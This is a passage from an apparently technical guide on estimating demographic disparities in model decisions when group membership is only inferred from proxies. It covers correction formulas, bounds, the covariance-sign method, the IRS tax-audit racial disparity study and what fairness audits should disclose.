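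The second estimate is about as precise as a direct estimate from 900 people. The third is more precise, but it becomes biased when independence fails. When approval rates within each true group differ by about 4 points or more between proxy labels, the second estimate is typically closer to the truth. The test in the previous subsection would detect a 4-point difference only about 9% of the time, so it is a poor way to choose between the two estimates.

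These methods work poorly if the people who volunteer their true group differ from everyone else. If the auditor estimates group shares separately for each decision, a low response rate among refused applicants reduces precision but need not cause bias. But the estimate is biased if, among refused applicants with the same proxy label, members of one group are more willing to answer.

### Choosing whom to ask

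The exact formula in the 2021 paper by Awasthi and colleagues uses the proxy's error rates among people the model approves. They derived it for true positive rates, so every quantity refers to people with a positive outcome. Let d₁ and d₀ be the proxy's error rates among approved members of groups 1 and 0. Let L₁ be the share of people who are approved and have label 1, and L₀ the share who are approved and have label 0. With b₁ and b₀ as the sizes of the two groups, the formula is equivalent to

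r(1) = [(1 − d₀)L₁ − d₀L₀] ÷ [b₁(1 − d₁ − d₀)]

r(0) = [(1 − d₁)L₀ − d₁L₁] ÷ [b₀(1 − d₁ − d₀)].

The same algebra works for approval rates. In the earlier example with wealthier areas, d₁ is 30%, d₀ is 10%, L₁ is 13.8% and L₀ is 40.2%. The formulas give the correct approval rates of 46.7% and 57.1%.

Awasthi and colleagues write the result in terms of four error rates, two among everyone with a positive outcome and two among those the model approves. The first two affect the result only through the share of people with each label, which the auditor can count without knowing anyone's group. The auditor needs to know people's groups only for d₁, d₀ and the group sizes.

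To keep the number of known groups small, they propose active sampling, which means choosing whom to ask according to what the proxy already suggests:

1. Draw a random batch of people with a positive outcome, find out their true groups and estimate the group sizes.
2. Draw another batch and sort it by how uncertain the proxy is about each person.
3. Find out the true groups of the most uncertain people and recalculate the error rates.
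4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates barely change.

In the census data, selecting people whose proxy guesses were especially likely to be wrong required knowing the true sex of far fewer people than random sampling did. The comparison used the true sex of everyone selected and the proxy's guess for everyone else. Direct estimates from small random samples had much larger errors.

Step 3 selects the people whose proxy labels are least certain. These labels are also wrong most often, so error rates calculated from them alone are too high for the population. An auditor can avoid this by giving these people a higher chance of selection instead of always choosing them, and then weighting each answer by the inverse of that person's chance of selection. Awasthi and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees for their procedure to future work.

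### Bounds without an independence assumption

The bounds of Kallus, Mao and Zhou extend the earlier count of approved applicants, which put the lender's true gap between −44.8 and +17.1 points, to proxies with any number of values. Among people with proxy value z, let p be the share who belong to group 1 and q the share the model approves. The share who are both in group 1 and approved must lie between

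max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

Averaging these limits over all values of z and dividing by group 1's share of the population gives the lowest and highest possible approval rates for group 1. The width of this range depends on how much uncertainty the proxy leaves. The unknown share can vary by at most 2 points if 2% of people with a given name and address belong to group 1, but by 50 points if p and q are both 50%.

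Bharti and colleagues calculate worst cases for the true and false positive rates when the auditor knows even less. Their auditor knows how often the proxy mislabels members of each group overall, but not how the errors divide between people with different outcomes, so any of the errors could fall among the people the metric covers.

Suppose 1,800 members of group 1 and 5,600 members of group 0 would repay, and the model's true positive rates are 55% for group 1 and 75% for group 0. With the usual proxy and independent errors, 2,000 repayers get label 1 and the model approves 1,212 of them, while 5,400 get label 0 and it approves 3,978. Across all applicants, the proxy gives label 1 to 700 members of group 0 and label 0 to 600 members of group 1. The disparity is most negative if all 1,300 of these people would repay and the model approved the 700 and refused the 600.

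Group 1 then has 2,000 − 700 + 600 = 1,900 repayers, of whom the model approved 1,212 − 700 = 512, or 27%. Group 0 has 5,500 repayers, of whom the model approved 4,678, or 85%. The gap is −58 points. Reversing the decisions for the mislabelled people gives the other end of the range, +34 points. If the auditor knew the proxy's errors among repayers, the range would shrink to about −45 to +23 points.

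For each label and outcome, the formula requires the number of approved people and the number of refused people each to be at least the number the proxy could have mislabelled. Here, label 1 covers 1,212 approved and 788 refused repayers, and both numbers exceed the 700 who could have been mislabelled. The auditor can check this requirement without knowing anyone's true group, which is an advantage over the independence assumption.

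Bharti and colleagues also find that a model with equal error rates across the proxy groups has the smallest worst-case gap only when the two kinds of labelling error are equally common. Even after the best adjustment, the lender's true positive rate gap could be as large as 46 points, because adjusting decisions does not make the proxy more accurate.

### Bounds from the signs of two covariances

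Ranges this wide often include zero. Elzayn and colleagues obtain narrower ones by assuming something about the direction of the violations but not their size. They combine the weighted estimator with a linear one, which is the slope from regressing the prediction on each person's probability p of belonging to group 1. If the probabilities are correct, then in a large sample

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Ŷ, A | p)] ÷ Var(A)

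linear gap = true gap + E[Cov(Ŷ, p | A)] ÷ Var(p).

The first covariance compares members of different groups who have the same probability. The second is the residual covariance with a probability in place of the label, so it compares members of the same group who have different probabilities. If both covariances are positive, the weighted gap is too low and the linear gap is too high, so the true gap lies between them. If both are negative, the weighted gap is too high and the linear gap is too low, and the true gap still lies between them. The same equations hold for true and false positive rates when the auditor restricts every calculation to people with the relevant outcome and uses probabilities that are correct for them.

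With two labels, the linear estimator is the same as the matrix correction. Everyone with label 1 has p = 0.774 and everyone with label 0 has p = 0.087, so the regression line passes through two points. Its slope is the difference in approval rates divided by the difference in probabilities, −13.7 ÷ 0.687, or −20 points. The weighted estimator gives −9.6 points. An auditor who believes that both covariances are negative, or that one is negative and the other zero, can report that group 1's approval rate is between 9.6 and 20 points lower.

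The two earlier examples of violations show when this works. In both, the true gap is −20 points:

| | Lower approval with label 1 | Higher approval with label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gap (points) | −17.7 | −1.6 |
| Linear gap (points) | −36.7 | −3.3 |
| Signs of the two covariances | Both negative | Opposite |
| Range contains the true gap | Yes | No |

In the second case, the lender favours people who appear to belong to group 1 but approves actual members less often than non-members with the same proxy label. An auditor who suspects that a lender is tailoring its decisions to the regulator's proxy should not rely on the same-sign condition.

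The condition also determines the direction of the disparity. The weighted gap always equals the linear gap multiplied by Var(p) ÷ Var(A), which lies between 0 and 1, so the two estimates have the same sign. If the true gap is between them, it has that sign too. The auditor can therefore cite the range as independent evidence about which group the model favours only if there is evidence for the signs of the covariances.

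That evidence can come from people whose groups are known. Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on voter files from six southern states, using models that predicted who would vote in 2016. In each state they took 150,000 voters and treated race as known for 1,500 of them to check the signs. They inferred the probabilities for everyone from names and census block groups. With sampling error included, the ranges contained the true gap in every state for demographic parity, true positive rates and false positive rates. They were 3.8 times narrower on average than those from the method of Kallus and colleagues, which consistently ran from about −50 to +50 points.

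On COMPAS, Elzayn and colleagues used 1,226 defendants, half of them with known race, and their ranges were 1.69 times narrower on average.

Part of the advantage in these comparisons comes simply from having information about race. A 100-point range made 3.8 times narrower is still about 26 points wide. A direct estimate of the demographic parity gap from a random sample of 1,500 voters would have a 95% confidence interval about 11 to 14 points wide, depending on the share of Black voters in the state. The sign method is more useful when the labelled people come from a different population, whose gap may differ but whose covariances probably have the same signs.

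### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, used the sign method to test whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The study covers about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits, and derives race probabilities from first names, surnames and census block groups. The decision Ŷ is whether the IRS audited the return.

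The weighted estimator gave a gap in audit rates of 0.81 percentage points, and the linear estimator gave 1.34. These gaps are large relative to the overall audit rate of about 0.5%, and they imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. With this many returns, sampling error was negligible compared with the difference between the two estimates. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues did not determine which group the IRS audited more often.

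Elzayn and colleagues expected both covariances to be positive. The first would be positive because, among people with similar names and addresses, Black taxpayers are less likely to be married, and unmarried people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-income workers, may face a higher risk of audit. The second would be positive because, among Black taxpayers, those with more distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes, and audit rates fall with income over part of the income range.

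They then checked the signs in North Carolina, where voter records include self-reported race. Matching by name and address linked about 2.5 million taxpayers to a voter record. Both covariances were positive and statistically significant, and remained so after weighting the sample to resemble the national population. Matches with voter files from six other states gave similar results.

The evidence was weaker for some subgroups. Among EITC claimants, both covariances had the expected sign, and the estimated gap was between about 2.0 and 2.9 points. Among other taxpayers, the two estimates were 0.10 and 0.18 points, but the second covariance was not clearly positive. In the North Carolina sample, their gap based on reported race was also slightly larger than the linear estimate. The upper limit is therefore doubtful for taxpayers who don't claim the EITC, and also for married couples who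 do and for people with high incomes.

The matched taxpayers are also a selected group, since they had to be registered to vote and have a name and address that matched only one record. The national bounds require only that the two covariances have the same signs among everyone else as among the matched taxpayers. This is a weaker assumption than that North Carolina's audit gap, or the size of its covariances, is the same across the whole country.

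### How large a violation would change the conclusion

An auditor with no known groups can ask how badly independence would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Rearranging the earlier equation for the observed gap gives

true gap = [observed gap − residual covariance ÷ Var(Ã)] ÷ γ.

Everything on the right is known except the residual covariance, so the auditor can try a range of values. It is easier to judge whether a value is plausible when it is expressed as a difference in approval rates between labels. The table assumes the same difference within both true groups, with the lender's observed gap of −13.7 points:

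| Approval rate for label 1 minus label 0, within each group | Residual covariance | True gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| +10 points | +0.011 | −27.6 |
| 0 | 0 | −20.0 |
| −10 points | −0.011 | −12.4 |
| −20 points | −0.022 | −4.9 |
| −26.5 points | −0.029 | 0 |
| −30 points | −0.033 | +2.7 |

The disparity could be explained away only if, within the same true group, people with label 1 had approval rates 26.5 points lower than people without it. That difference would be large, but possible if the proxy and the model both depend heavily on neighbourhood. In the North Carolina insurance data, the residual part made up half of the observed Black–White gap. The same proportion here would reduce the lender's true gap to 10 points.

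If the 500 labelled people show no difference between labels on average, the 95% confidence interval for the residual term is about ±6.7 points. The true gap could then lie between about −30 and −10 points, before allowing for other sampling error. The disparity would disappear only if the residual term reached −13.7, which is outside the interval. The auditor can therefore conclude that the model approves group 1 less often, although the sample is too small to establish independence.

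### What an audit should disclose

The corrected gap alone does not let a reader judge any of this. An audit should also report:

- **The raw results.** These are the rates for each proxy label, the number of people with each label and the number left out by a cut-off. With these figures, readers can apply a different correction.
- **The proxy's errors.** The audit should give the full confusion matrix and state which population it comes from. For error-rate metrics, it should give a separate matrix for each outcome.
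- **The assumption.** The audit should state which independence condition it uses and why that condition is plausible for the model's inputs.
- **The evidence.** If the auditor tested the assumption, the report should give the number of people in each combination of true group and label, and a confidence interval for the violation. "No significant violation" can simply mean that 30 people were too few.
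- **The range.** This includes the bounds, what they assume, and the residual covariance at which the disparity would vanish.

The confidence interval should also include uncertainty about the proxy. The corrected gap has a standard error of 1.6 points if the lender treats the proxy's error rates as known, and 1.9 points if it accounts for having estimated them from 500 people. In the tax study, Elzayn and colleagues first calculated intervals that took the race probabilities as given. When they used a dual bootstrap to account for uncertainty in those probabilities, the estimates became only slightly less precise.

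A bootstrap does not correct probabilities that are systematically wrong for the people in the audit. The name-and-address method tended to overstate the probability of being Black in the six-state voter data, but appeared to understate it among EITC claimants in North Carolina. If true group membership rises by only 8 points for every 10-point rise in the stated probability, the linear estimator will estimate a 20-point gap as 16 points, even when independence holds. Elzayn and colleagues suggest regressing the true group on the probability among people whose group is known, and using the fitted values as the new probabilities. An audit should report the results before and after this adjustment.
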